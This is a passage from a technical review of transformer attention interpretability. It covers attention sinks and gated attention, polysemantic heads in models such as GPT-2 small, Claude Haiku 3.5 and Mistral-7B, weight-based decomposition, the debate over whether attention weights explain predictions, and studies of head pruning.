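Barbero and colleagues propose that it is useful for many heads to do nothing because this slows the mixing of information across tokens. Each attention head mixes information from several tokens, and after many layers the vectors at different positions could become so similar that the model can no longer tell them apart.

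They prove an upper bound on how much a change to one token can affect another token several layers later. The bound sums over all the routes information can take through the layers, and each route contributes in proportion to the product of the attention weights along it. In the worked example, a route through two heads contributes 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04 without a sink, and 0.007 × 0.007, or about 0.00005, with one.

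Barbero and colleagues tested this in Gemma 7B by changing one word of a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best". The change affected the vectors of other tokens much more when they had removed the start token. However, removing the start token may also damage the model in other ways. When they trained a small model that always had a start token, its loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56 without it. If Gemma depends on its start token as much, the test compares a working model with a badly damaged one.

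The hypothesis also predicts more sinks in larger models, which have more layers and heads to mix information. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads with an average weight above 0.8 on the start token was 46% in the 8B model, 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model. This fits the prediction, but three models are too few to rule out other effects of size.

The evidence on context length is mixed. Barbero and colleagues trained models with about 120 million parameters and found almost no sinks with contexts of 128 tokens but many with longer ones. In Sun and colleagues' 7B models, lengthening the maximum context from 256 to 4,096 tokens raised the share of sink heads only from 42% to 46%. When they trained a model to predict only the tokens at positions 2,048 to 4,096, the share fell to 1.2%. If sinks mainly prevented too much mixing in long texts, this model should have had many.

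Sun and colleagues suggest instead that sinks help heads ignore distant text when nearby words are enough for the prediction. The two experiments don't directly contradict each other, because one shortened the texts and the other ignored the loss at early positions. But limiting the mixing in long texts can't be the only reason sinks form.

### Giving heads an off switch

If sinks exist because heads need a way to do nothing, they should disappear when heads get a better one. Gated attention, which Qiu and colleagues applied to large language models in 2025, multiplies a head's output at position i by a number g_i that the model computes from the residual stream there:

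output(i) = g_i · Σ_j weight(i, j) · v_j

Here v_j is the value vector at position j. When g_i is close to zero, the head contributes almost nothing wherever it attends. Sun and colleagues tried several kinds of gate in their 7B model:

| Gate | Sink heads | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| One for each number in a head's output | 4.5% | 202 | 10.0 |
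| One for each head | 6.4% | 186 | 10.1 |
| One shared by all heads | 31.2% | 316 | 10.2 |
| One for each head, the same for every input | 41.3% | 1,884 | 10.1 |

The gates in the last two rows leave most of the sinks in place, because a shared gate can't switch off one head while another works, and a fixed gate can't switch a head off for some tokens and on for others. The two effective gates are separate for each head and respond to the text, and they remove nearly all the sinks with no loss in perplexity. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) found the same effect in Pythia-410M, where a gate lowered average attention to the first token from 8.4% to 1.3%.

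A simpler design adds 1 to the denominator of the softmax, as though there were an extra token with a score and a value of zero:

weight(i, j) = e^score(i, j) / (1 + Σ_k e^score(i, k))

The weights can now sum to less than one. With four tokens that each score −5, they sum to 0.026. Xiao and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter model this way, but it still relied on its first tokens, with a perplexity of 19.90 when it kept one of them and 18.01 when it kept four. The learned start token worked better, as did Gu and colleagues' learned keys. According to MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable*, OpenAI has since adopted the sink mechanism in its models too.

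*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* reports that removing sinks completely made performance worse, while weakening them improved it. But Sun and colleagues' gated models had few sinks and normal perplexity, so not every design relies on sinks to perform well. Sinks may be necessary in a model that has no other way to switch off its heads.

The experiments with extra keys, sigmoids and gates strongly support Vig's null-position hypothesis. In each case, giving heads another way to do nothing removed most of the sinks on the first token. Large activations explain how sinks form in many models, and the benefit of less mixing may partly explain why inactive heads are useful.

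### Reading a dark first column

In GPT-2 small, the attention weight on the first token stays the same when the token's identity is removed. A large weight on the first token is therefore not evidence that a model uses that token's content.

The first token can still affect a head's output. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes measurements in which sink tokens contributed nearly the same vector to a head's output at every position. Such a contribution acts as a constant, which may matter to later layers but carries no information about what the text says.

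Deleting the first token is therefore a poor test of whether its content matters. Llama-2-13B failed completely without its first four tokens but recovered when four line breaks took their place. Better tests are to replace the first word with another and see whether the prediction changes, or to put a sentence in front of it and see whether the attention stays with the word or moves to the new first token.

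Leaving the first column out of a heatmap can also mislead. If we drop the first token from the second case of the worked example and rescale the remaining weights to sum to one, the other four tokens get 25% each. The head then seems to attend evenly to the whole text, even though it contributes almost nothing.

A head that attends to the first token throughout one text may still be important in another. For example, the apostrophe head in Gemma 7B would seem to have no function in a text without apostrophes. To find out what such a head does, researchers have to search many texts for the rare tokens where it attends elsewhere.

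Sinks at other positions need separate tests, because those tokens can contain information from earlier in the input. Examples include full stops and, in models that process images, some image patches. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites work arguing that sinks in such models carry global information that affects the output.

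## When one head has several patterns and one pattern spans several heads

Researchers call an attention head monosemantic if it performs only one function and polysemantic if it performs several unrelated ones. Several heads can also share a single function. A label such as "previous-token head" suggests that a head does one thing and that no other head is involved. Some heads come close to this, such as the apostrophe head in Gemma 7B, which attends either to an apostrophe or to the first token, but many don't.

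### Line widths, split words and years

Researchers at Anthropic first knew one early-layer head in Claude Haiku 3.5 as a line-width head. At a line break, it attends to the previous line break and computes the length of the line, with help from heads in the layer before that count characters. When Luger and colleagues looked at the head's strongest examples in HeadVis, they found two more patterns:

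| Pattern | Reading token | Attended token |
|---|---|---|
| Line width | line break | previous line break |
| Split words | "ability" | "interpret" |
| Split years | "776" | "1" |

The years appear because the model's tokenizer splits every year from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, so 1776 becomes "1" and "776". The three patterns accounted for most of the examples Luger and colleagues saw.

In a heatmap, the split words and split years would both look like attention to the previous token, and both could be described as joining the pieces of something the tokenizer has split. To see whether the head treats them differently, Luger and colleagues used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. They took the pairs of tokens for which the head wrote the largest outputs, and plotted the queries, keys and outputs separately, each along its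 first few directions. The three patterns formed separate clusters in all three plots. They labelled the points using fixed rules about the tokens (for a year, a three-digit number that attends to a "1" just before it), so the labels didn't come from the clusters.

PCA shows where vectors differ, but those differences don't always affect attention. Suppose the queries for words and years differ greatly along a direction in which every key is zero. The plot would show two clusters, but the difference between them would not change the dot products. The plot can also leave out directions in which the queries differ in ways that do affect attention. Luger and colleagues therefore use PCA to suggest hypotheses. They are fairly confident that this head is polysemantic because the clusters agree with the tokens involved. A more direct test would build three heads, one for each pattern, and check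 whether together they reproduce the original head's output. Nobody has done this for the line-width head.

Luger and colleagues split the attention scores for some examples into features and found a simple match between "the current token is 1" and a feature for a year's three-digit ending. This suggests that the head links the two halves of any year from 1000 to 1999. But when they tried different years in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. They don't explain the cutoff. The tokenizer isn't an obvious reason, since it splits 1987 the same way as 1986. Nothing in the heatmaps or feature scores suggested a limit, so even a well-understood pattern can have exceptions that only show up in systematic tests.

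### One function or many similar ones

The number of functions a head has also depends on how broadly we describe them. Earlier work on Haiku identified an answer-selection head, which attends to the correct option in a multiple-choice question. None of its strongest examples in ordinary text were multiple-choice questions, and PCA showed one continuous cloud instead of clusters.

Luger and colleagues examined the features behind one head's attention in a multiple-choice question, a sentiment classification and a dialogue between two speakers. In each case, the head attended to and copied content that the model had marked as relevant, but the features were different. For example, the query feature for multiple-choice answers never occurs together with the key feature for sentiment. The head could have one general function or a collection of functions with the same structure.

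The researchers passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key matrix and looked for other features that gave similar results. The closest ones marked relevant content in other kinds of text. These features are almost at right angles in the residual stream, but the key matrix brings them close together, so the head can respond to all of them in the same way. In the same test on the line-width head, however, the features closest to a year feature were all about years.

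Luger and colleagues think the answer-selection head is probably monosemantic, though they aren't fully convinced. They examined only a handful of examples, and the description "content marked as relevant" is too vague to check against every text.

### A survey of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, estimated how common polysemantic heads are. For each layer of GPT-2 small, they joined the 64-number results of the 12 heads into a 768-number vector and trained a sparse autoencoder on it.

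Each feature is a direction with 768 numbers, 64 for each head. If d_k is the part of the direction that belongs to head k, that head's share of the feature is:

share(k) = ‖d_k‖ / Σ_m ‖d_m‖

If a feature came equally from all 12 heads, each head's share would be 8%. For every head, the researchers inspected the ten features with the highest shares by hand, looking at the texts that activate each feature, the tokens it draws on and the words it makes more likely. In 14 heads, all ten features were closely related. The other 130 heads, or 90%, had features that seemed unrelated.

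The autoencoder features of one of these heads, 10.2, suggested that it copies digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and helps complete web addresses. To check this without the autoencoder, the researchers made a set of test texts for each task and ablated the heads of layer 10 one at a time. In both sets, removing 10.2 did more damage than removing any other head in the layer, which confirms that it contributes to both tasks.

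Kissane and colleagues say "at least" 90% of heads are polysemantic, because a head whose first ten features are related could have other functions further down the list. But the estimate could also be too high. All ten features of head 5.10 track the topic of the text. The annotator counted the head as polysemantic because some of the topics were unrelated, but tracking topics could reasonably be considered a single function. The answer-selection head raises the same difficulty. The survey is good evidence that most heads in GPT-2 small have varied outputs, but the exact percentage depends on one person's judgement of what counts as related.

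Head 4.11 is one of the clearest cases of a head with a single function. Kissane and colleagues identified it as a previous-token head based on all of its top features, which agrees with its heatmap and Yedidia's experiments. Head 8.6, the probable list head, isn't in their table of notable heads, so the survey isn't evidence for or against its list pattern. Their method also had difficulty with layer 8, where only 60% of the features they sampled were interpretable, the lowest figure for any layer of the model.

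### What head 8.6 passes on

Kissane and colleagues discuss head 8.6 in the task of choosing between "John" and "Mary". Wang and colleagues had found that the inhibition heads pass on the position of the repeated name, but couldn't say how the model represents it. The autoencoder results suggest that the signal indicates whether the repeated name came before or after the word "and".

To test this, the researchers replaced the outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from altered prompts. One set of prompts had different names, extra text at the beginning and more text between the two occurrences of the repeated name, but kept that name on the same side of "and". Their outputs preserved 93% of the logit difference, measured against removing the outputs altogether. Changing only "and" to "alongside" preserved about 43%. So the signal can't simply be the distance between the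 two occurrences of the name, which had seemed possible from the earlier experiments.

"Inhibition head" is also an incomplete name for head 8.6, because the signal that passes through it can raise attention as well as lower it. In "Mary and John … John", the signal lowers head 9.9's attention to the name after "and", which is the wrong answer, while in "John and Mary … John" it raises attention to the name after "and", which is the right answer. Eight pairs of features accounted for 62% of the variation in these scores over 100 prompts.

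Two names joined by "and" form a short list, which may be why a head that attends to list items takes part in the name task. This explanation fits the finding that steering head 8.6 and two similar heads selects an object by its place in a list. Kissane and colleagues didn't test longer lists.

### Heads that only look redundant

Heads with the same label can have different functions. GPT-2 small has two induction heads in layer 5, 5.1 and 5.5. Kissane and colleagues ran the model on repeated random tokens and measured how much attention each head gave to the token that should come next. When only one preceding token matched, 5.5 gave that next token about 70% of its attention and 5.1 gave it less than 30%. When two or more matched, 5.1 also gave it over 70%.

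An experiment on ordinary text confirmed the difference. It used passages where at least two tokens matched, and replaced the second-to-last token so that only the last still matched. Head 5.1's average attention to the expected token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43. Head 5.1 therefore specialises in longer repeats, a difference that is lost when both are simply counted as "induction heads".

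### Where the heads of Mistral-7B attend

Larger models also have few heads with a single pattern. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, measured all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B on passages of 2,048 tokens from four novels. Oskin sorted each head's attention into twelve categories, such as the previous token, tokens 17 to 64 back, or an earlier copy of the current token. Attention to sinks, about 60% of the total, didn't count. The table shows which category got the most attention in each head:

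| Category with the largest share | Heads |
|---|---|
| Content words at least 65 tokens back | 490 |
| Previous token | 214 |
| Tokens 17 to 64 back | 208 |
| Current token | 69 |
| Any other category | 43 |

For the median head, the largest category accounted for only 23% of the attention. Oskin classified one of the model's 1,024 heads as nearly pure, 18 as mixed, and the other 1,005 as diffuse. So at least 195 of the 214 heads that favour the previous token are diffuse, and "previous-token head" would be a misleading name for most of them.

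A head whose attention falls into several categories isn't necessarily polysemantic. One that averages evenly over the last 50 tokens, for example, might have a single function. Conversely, the line-width head's attention to split words and to split years would fall into one category, attention to the previous token. The result also depends on how finely one divides attention into categories. When Oskin merged the twelve categories into four families, 191 heads counted as almost purely local.

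### Splitting the weights into simpler parts

These surveys treat each head as a unit and count its functions. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) instead derive the units from the weights, without assuming that they follow the boundaries between heads. They trained a small language model with 67 million parameters, four layers and six heads per layer, then decomposed the 28 million parameters outside the token vectors.

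The basic unit is a rank-one matrix, like the pieces of head 8.6 that Merullo and colleagues got from the singular value decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues instead train their parts to match what the model actually uses:

1. They write each of the 24 weight matrices as a sum of many rank-one parts, plus a small remainder.
2. A second network estimates, for each token in a text, how much the model needs each part there, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully).
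3. They weaken or remove the parts that seem unnecessary, sometimes at random and sometimes in the combination that a search finds most damaging.
4. They adjust the parts and the estimates so that the model's output stays nearly the same while it needs as few parts as possible. An extra penalty on parts that the model needs often encourages the method to separate functions that could otherwise share a part.

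Training repeats the last three steps many times. Testing different combinations matters because two parts can cancel each other out. If one part adds 3 to a score and another subtracts 3, removing both leaves the score unchanged, so both would look unnecessary. Removing either one alone changes the score by 3, which shows that both affect it.

The method had room for 38,912 parts but used only about 10,000. At a typical token, the model needed about 205 of them.

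These parts can span several heads because a layer has one large query matrix, whose output contains 128 numbers for each of the six heads. A query part reads a single number from the residual stream but can write something different into each head's query. Key parts work in the same way. The score in head h is then a sum over pairs of parts (leaving out the division by √d):

score_h(i, j) = Σ_c Σ_e q_c(i) · s_h(c, e, i − j) · k_e(j)

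Here q_c(i) is the value of query part c at position i, and k_e(j) is the value of key part e at position j. The factor s_h(c, e, i − j) is the strength of the interaction between these two parts in head h. It depends on the distance between the tokens because the model uses rotary position encoding.

### One pair of parts behind attention to recent tokens

In layer 1 of this model, head 1.1 gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token, more than any other head in the layer, so by the usual standard it is the previous-token head. Other heads in the layer also attend substantially to the previous token.

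Bushnaq and colleagues traced this attention to query part 316 (q:316) and key part 329 (k:329). The model needs q:316 on 96.7% of tokens and k:329 on 99.8%. In head 1.1 and several others, their interaction is strongest at short distances and weak or negative at long ones. This resembles the idealised rotary head that Barbero and colleagues described, which finds the previous token using rotations alone.

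The researchers then removed the query parts of layer 1 one at a time and measured average attention at each distance. Removing q:316 sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had given them much attention. Removing any other query part made no visible difference. Subtracting only the pair's contribution from the attention scores on individual prompts had a similar effect to removing q:316. This second check tests the pair alone, whereas removing q:316 also removes its interactions with other key parts.

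The experiments show that the attention of several heads depends on q:316, but it is less certain that the heads share one mechanism. If the number that q:316 reads is about the same at every token, the part just adds a fixed vector to each head's query. If several heads had each learned a separate fixed query, the decomposition could represent them all with a single part, and removing that part would weaken all of them at once. In the forum discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, one of the researchers acknowledges that the method would have trouble separating several functions in the same layer if the model used all of them at every token.

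### Whether the heads carry different information

If several heads attend to recent tokens, they may all copy the same information, or each may copy a different part of it. Each head can read only 128 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions, so several heads together could copy more information than a single head could.

Bushnaq and colleagues compared the parts of the stream that the heads' OV circuits read from, giving more weight to directions in which real data vary. The heads overlapped about as much as random matrices would, or slightly less. Random subspaces also overlap. Without the weighting, two random 128-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional stream overlap by about a sixth on average. The directions that the heads write to overlapped about as much as random ones, or slightly more.

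These results weakly suggest that the heads read different information. The differences from the random level are very small, and the researchers call the effects very weak. Measuring overlap also doesn't show which information later layers use. Yedidia's "ninja turtle" experiment suggests that such heads are partly redundant in GPT-2 small, which is a different model.

Attention to the previous word can carry information about its meaning even when the attention does not depend on which word it is, as another example from the same small model shows. After "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 59%. Bushnaq and colleagues traced part of this prediction to layer 3, where a generally active key part and a value part at "princess" bring forward the information that the word refers to a female. Removing one output part of that layer changed the top prediction to "his".

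### The same query part and earlier punctuation

Query part q:316 also interacts with k:119, which responds to punctuation, brackets, line breaks and some common words such as "the" and "and". k:119 is necessary at 16% of tokens. The two tend to interact most strongly at longer distances, and in most of the layer's heads their interaction contributes to attention to earlier full stops, commas and line breaks.

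The query part is almost always active, so the presence of punctuation in the text determines whether this pair has an effect. An example with invented numbers shows how one head can then have two patterns. Suppose the head can attend only to a comma ten tokens back and to the two most recent tokens:

| | Comma, ten back | Two back | Previous token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added by q:316 and k:329 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
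| Added by q:316 and k:119 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Total score | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Attention weight | 86.7% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Weight without k:119 | 1.6% | 11.7% | 86.7% |

If an ordinary word replaced the comma, the head would look like a previous-token head instead of a punctuation head, even though its query would be the same.

In the real model, the balance differs between heads. Head 1.4 attends to punctuation many tokens back, while heads 1.0 and 1.5 attend to it a few tokens back. Head 1.2 shows only a mild effect at very short distances. In head 1.1, the pair mainly seems to make punctuation tokens attend to themselves, so it doesn't simply turn the previous-token head into one that attends far back. Head 1.3's behavior was less clear. These descriptions are based on attention patterns on selected prompts.

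Information about earlier punctuation could help a model close brackets or tell whether the current text is inside a quotation. The separators might also hold summaries of the text before them. Bushnaq and colleagues found that the value parts most associated with k:119 mostly respond to punctuation and similar tokens, but they didn't trace how this information affects the model's predictions.

Some functions are concentrated mostly in a single head. Query part q:308 responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". It matters mostly when an earlier "it", "there" or "here" activates one of two key parts, as in "there is". This interaction is strongest in head 1.3, weaker in 1.5 and nearly absent elsewhere. It is also imprecise, since the verb sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

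### Whether the head is the right unit

The line-width head is a good reason to analyze units smaller than a head, since one description can't cover line breaks, split words and years. It is also a reason to be careful with ablation. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) points out that removing a polysemantic head disrupts several functions at once, so the damage shows that the head matters but not which function mattered. The problem is smaller when the test covers one narrow task, as in the two experiments on head 10.2, though the head's other functions can still affect the result.

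Several heads in Goodfire's model share the work of attending to recent tokens, which is a reason to study units that cross head boundaries. A researcher who studied only head 1.1 would miss much of this behaviour. Ablating only that head might also make previous-token information seem unimportant, because the other heads would still supply some of it.

However, the softmax works on one head at a time, so it is hard to stop treating the head as a unit. In the example above, the recent-token pair adds the same 4 points to the previous token's score in both cases, but that token's weight is 86.7% in one and 11.7% in the other. The weights depend on all the pairs that contribute to the head's scores, so a complete explanation has to include the head as well as the parts.

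Luger and colleagues also expect the natural unit of attention to look roughly like a head. They think a good decomposition would split the line-width head into three units and leave the answer-selection head as one. They suspect adding up heads with rank-one circuits can't reproduce every real head well. Goodfire's method avoids part of this problem because it sums many pairs of rank-one parts before the softmax, while separate small heads would each have their own softmax. But a complex function may then involve so many parts that it is no easier to understand than the original head.

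The two groups also differ in what they count as a function spread over several heads. Luger and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that they had no confirmed example in a real language model. They were looking for behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head and becomes clear only when several are viewed together. Goodfire's result, published the month before, probably doesn't meet this standard, because attention to recent tokens is visible in the individual heads. Bushnaq and colleagues avoid calling it "attention head superposition", a term they reserve for layers that perform more computations than the number of heads those computations are spread across.

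A head can be polysemantic without this kind of superposition because it can write along many directions. A single neuron writes along only one, so later layers need other neurons to tell its meanings apart. The line-width head could write line lengths along some directions and information about years along others, and later layers could read each separately. Luger and colleagues haven't determined whether the head does this.

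Goodfire's model is small, which limits how far its results apply. It has 24 heads, compared with 144 in GPT-2 small and 1,024 in Mistral-7B, and the analysis of attention focuses on one of its four layers. With only six heads per layer, a model may have to share functions between heads more than a larger model does. Larger models may also put more functions into each head, as *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* suggests. The surveys of GPT-2 and Mistral can't settle this because they measured different things.

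The decomposition is also incomplete, even for this small model. The original model has a loss of 2.71, and all the parts together, without the remainder, give 2.72. Keeping only the parts that the method marks as necessary raises the loss to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cutoff, which the original model reached after about 8 to 12% of its training compute. A long enough search can also find combinations of parts marked as unnecessary whose removal ruins the output.

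The princess example shows how much a simple explanation can leave out. Six parts were enough to predict "her" with a probability of 90%, higher than the full model's 59%. But a search found a way to weaken or remove other parts that lowered the probability to below 0.05%. A version that held up better under this test needed 150 parts, and its probability still fell to 44%.

Because q:316 writes separately into each head's query, researchers could remove its effect from one head at a time and measure which predictions get worse. Removing the effect from different heads should damage different predictions if the heads carry different information about recent tokens, but removing it from any one head should do little harm if they are mostly redundant.

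## Whether an attention pattern explains a prediction

Someone looking at a heatmap may conclude that the model gave its answer because it attended to the highlighted words. In 2019, two pairs of researchers disagreed about whether that conclusion is sound. They studied an older type of text classifier with only one attention layer, where the question is easier to test than in a transformer.

### Different weights, same prediction

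In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained models to classify texts, answer questions and judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their main model was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word in both directions and produces a vector for each word. The attention layer gives each vector a weight and adds up the weighted vectors, and a final layer uses the sum to make the prediction.

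If attention explains the prediction, words with large attention weights should also matter by other measures. Jain and Wallace compared attention with the gradient, which estimates how much a small change to a word would change the output, and with the effect of deleting the word. They ranked the words by each measure and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average τ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across the data sets, and between attention and deletion from 0.05 to 0.44. Gradients and deletion usually agreed better with each other than either did with attention.

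If attention weights explain a prediction, very different weights should give a different prediction. To test this, Jain and Wallace changed only the attention weights in trained models. They shuffled the weights at random, and also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the output by no more than 0.01 in total variation distance (0.05 for question answering). For one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste", while the search found weights that highlighted "was". Both gave an output of 0.01, which is strongly negative. Shuffling the weights for this review changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

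For many texts, different attention weights could give much the same prediction, with one clear exception. When a model recognised diabetes in a hospital discharge summary, changing the weights usually changed the prediction. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words in those summaries are decisive.

In a BiLSTM, the vector at "was" can contain information from the whole review, including "waste", so attention to "was" doesn't show that the word itself matters. Jain and Wallace also tested a simpler model in which each vector depends on only one word. In that model, attention's average τ with gradients was much higher, between 0.48 and 0.84. Transformers also mix information between positions. For example, Pythia stores John's opinion of parties at a comma.

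### A stricter test

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that Jain and Wallace had set the attention weights by hand, separately for each text. A trained attention layer computes its weights from the text and might never produce those alternatives. It is also easy to find alternative weights that give nearly the same prediction when a film review averages 179 tokens and the output is a single number. Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests.

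One test replaces the learned attention weights with equal ones. On two sets of news articles, this lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, by less than 0.01. Learned attention weights can't explain much about a model that does almost as well without them, so Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped those data sets.

Another test is to retrain the model from different random starting points and measure how much the attention weights normally vary. They varied a lot for summaries of patients without diabetes, which makes the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found for those summaries less surprising.

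The main test trains a second model, the adversary, to copy the original's predictions while attending elsewhere. For each text, it minimises:

TVD(predictions) − λ · KL(attention weights)

Total variation distance (TVD) and Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) both measure the difference between two distributions. A larger λ pushes the attention further from the original. The table reports the difference between the new and original attention weights as the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is 0 for identical weights and 0.693 for weights with no overlap. Swapping weights of 90% and 10% between two words gives a JSD of 0.37.

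| Data set | F1, learned weights | F1, equal weights | F1, adversary | JSD of adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.775 | 0.409 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.942 | 0.481 |
| Film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.906 | 0.405 |
| Single sentences from reviews | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.823 | 0.514 |

A trained model can therefore attend very differently and predict about equally well, which supports part of Jain and Wallace's claim. But on the diabetes data, raising the JSD to 0.646 lowered F1 to 0.690. The search on individual texts had made the weights look easier to manipulate than they are.

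The last test gives the weights to a simple model that looks at each word separately, to see whether they point to informative words:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film reviews | Single sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.863 | 0.812 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.888 | 0.817 |
| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.905 | 0.824 |
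| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.700 | 0.592 |

The simple model did better with the BiLSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself, so the BiLSTM's weights aren't arbitrary. It did badly with the adversary's weights on three of the four data sets. But an adversary that attends to "was" may be using information about "waste" found there, which the simple model can't do because it sees each word separately. The result is therefore weaker evidence against Jain and Wallace than it looks. The test shows whether the weights mark informative words, but not whether they correctly describe how the adversary reached its prediction.

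Wiegreffe and Pinter disagree with Jain and Wallace less than their papers' titles suggest. They accept that attention doesn't provide the one true explanation of a prediction, but argue that it can provide a plausible one.

Neither result applies directly to language models. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that the debate mostly concerned BiLSTM classifiers with a single attention mechanism. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, and the residual stream carries information past all of them. The findings also depend on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that for question answering and sentence inference, training an adversary didn't produce different attention weights.

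### Weight times vector

Even within a single head, a token's attention weight alone can be misleading, because the token contributes that weight times its transformed vector (its value vector multiplied by the output matrix).

Suppose a head gives 0.8 of its attention to the first token and 0.2 to "pink", and the transformed vectors have only two numbers (all invented):

| Token | Weight | Transformed vector | Its length | Contribution | Length of contribution |
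|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.8 | (0.06, 0.08) | 0.1 | (0.048, 0.064) | 0.08 |
| pink | 0.2 | (1.8, 2.4) | 3 | (0.36, 0.48) | 0.60 |

"Pink" has a quarter of the first token's weight but contributes 7.5 times as much. Attention sinks are an extreme case of this.

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) measured the length of each contribution in BERT and found that separators contribute little. Each contribution is a vector multiplied by an attention weight, and the two partly cancel out because larger weights tend to fall on shorter vectors. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for [SEP], −0.34 for [CLS] and −0.25 for commas and full stops, but only −0.06 for other tokens.

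BERT also seems to reduce the influence of common words by giving them shorter transformed vectors. A word's rarity had a correlation of 0.75 with the length of its transformed vector but only 0.06 with its attention weight, so a heatmap of the weights would show almost none of this effect.

Researchers can check a translation model's attention against human judgement, because people can mark which German word corresponds to which English one. Kobayashi and colleagues paired each English word with the German word that had the largest weight, and then with the one that had the largest contribution. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with weights and 25.0% with contributions, compared with 28.4% for a standard alignment program.

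These figures are for the English word that the model had just read. The best error rates for the word it was about to write were 47.7% and 41.4%. In one example, the model had just read "a" and was about to write "student". Heads in early layers attended to "ein", the German for "a", and heads in later layers attended to "Schüler", the German for "student". A heatmap from an early layer could therefore show correctly which words correspond and still explain the next word poorly.

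The length of a contribution doesn't show its effect on the prediction either. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel out, and later layers may not use a vector's direction.

### Removing heads from trained models

Removing a head directly tests its effect on the model's output. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, did this with an English-to-French transformer, which has an encoder that reads the English sentence and a decoder that writes the French one. The full model scored 36.05 on BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches a human one.

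They set the output of each of the encoder's 96 heads to zero, one head at a time. Only eight removals made a statistically significant difference, and four of those improved the score. The largest drop was 0.53 points. Keeping only the best head in a layer also had little effect on the score for most layers, but doing so in the last layer of cross-attention, where the decoder reads from the encoder, lowered it by 13.56 points.

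The model can't lose 88 of its 96 heads at once, although many are dispensable individually because others provide similar information. When Michel and colleagues removed heads from across the whole model, starting with those that seemed least important, they could remove about 20% before the translations got noticeably worse. In a BERT model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, they could remove about 40%. Beyond that, performance dropped sharply.

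Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed far more heads by letting the model adapt. They multiplied the output of each encoder head by a gate and continued training with a penalty for open gates:

loss = translation loss + λ · Σ_h P(gate h is open)

The gates settled close to fully open or fully closed. An English-to-Russian model with only 10 of its 48 encoder heads stayed within 0.15 BLEU of the full model. On film subtitles, which have shorter sentences, four heads were enough to stay within 0.25 BLEU. Voita and colleagues kept the decoder fixed so that it couldn't compensate for the closed heads.

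The heads with recognisable patterns lasted longest. Some attended to the previous or next word, and others linked grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. The best head for finding a verb's object gave the object the largest weight 78% of the time, compared with 41% for always choosing the word at the most common distance from the verb. So in these models, a clear pattern was a fairly good sign that a head mattered.

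As the number of heads fell, some functions moved to other heads. For example, heads that had attended to neighbouring words also began to track grammar. The final model therefore shows how few heads the task requires after retraining, not how few the original model used. Training a small model from scratch worked less well than pruning. With 5 encoder heads, 9 decoder heads and 12 cross-attention heads, the pruned model scored 28.90 and a newly trained one 28.41, against about 29.6 for the full model.

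### Replacing learned patterns with fixed ones

If many heads only attend to neighbouring words, a model may not need to learn their attention patterns. *Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation* (Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann, 2020) replaced seven of the eight heads in each encoder layer with fixed patterns. Three put all their weight on the current, previous or next token. The other four spread it over the earlier text, the later text, or the whole sentence with more weight towards its start or its end.

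The models still learned the value and output matrices, so training determined what each head copied, but not where it looked. The table gives BLEU scores for models with six encoder and six decoder layers:

| Translation | 8 learned heads | 7 fixed, 1 learned | 8 fixed heads | 1 learned head only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 25.02 | 24.63 | 24.64 | 23.87 |
| German to English | 30.99 | 30.61 | 30.56 | 30.17 |
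| English to Vietnamese | 29.85 | 31.05 | 31.45 | 28.67 |
| Vietnamese to English | 26.15 | 29.16 | 28.97 | 25.03 |

The fixed patterns reduced translation quality very little with 2.9 million German–English sentence pairs and improved it with only 133,000 Vietnamese–English pairs. Raganato and colleagues had expected the improvement because a small data set may not be enough to learn even simple patterns.

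The previous-word pattern was especially important. Switching it off in every encoder layer after training lowered the score by 2.3 to 5.7 points, depending on the languages and the size of the decoder. Switching off the current-word pattern changed the score by at most 0.16 points.

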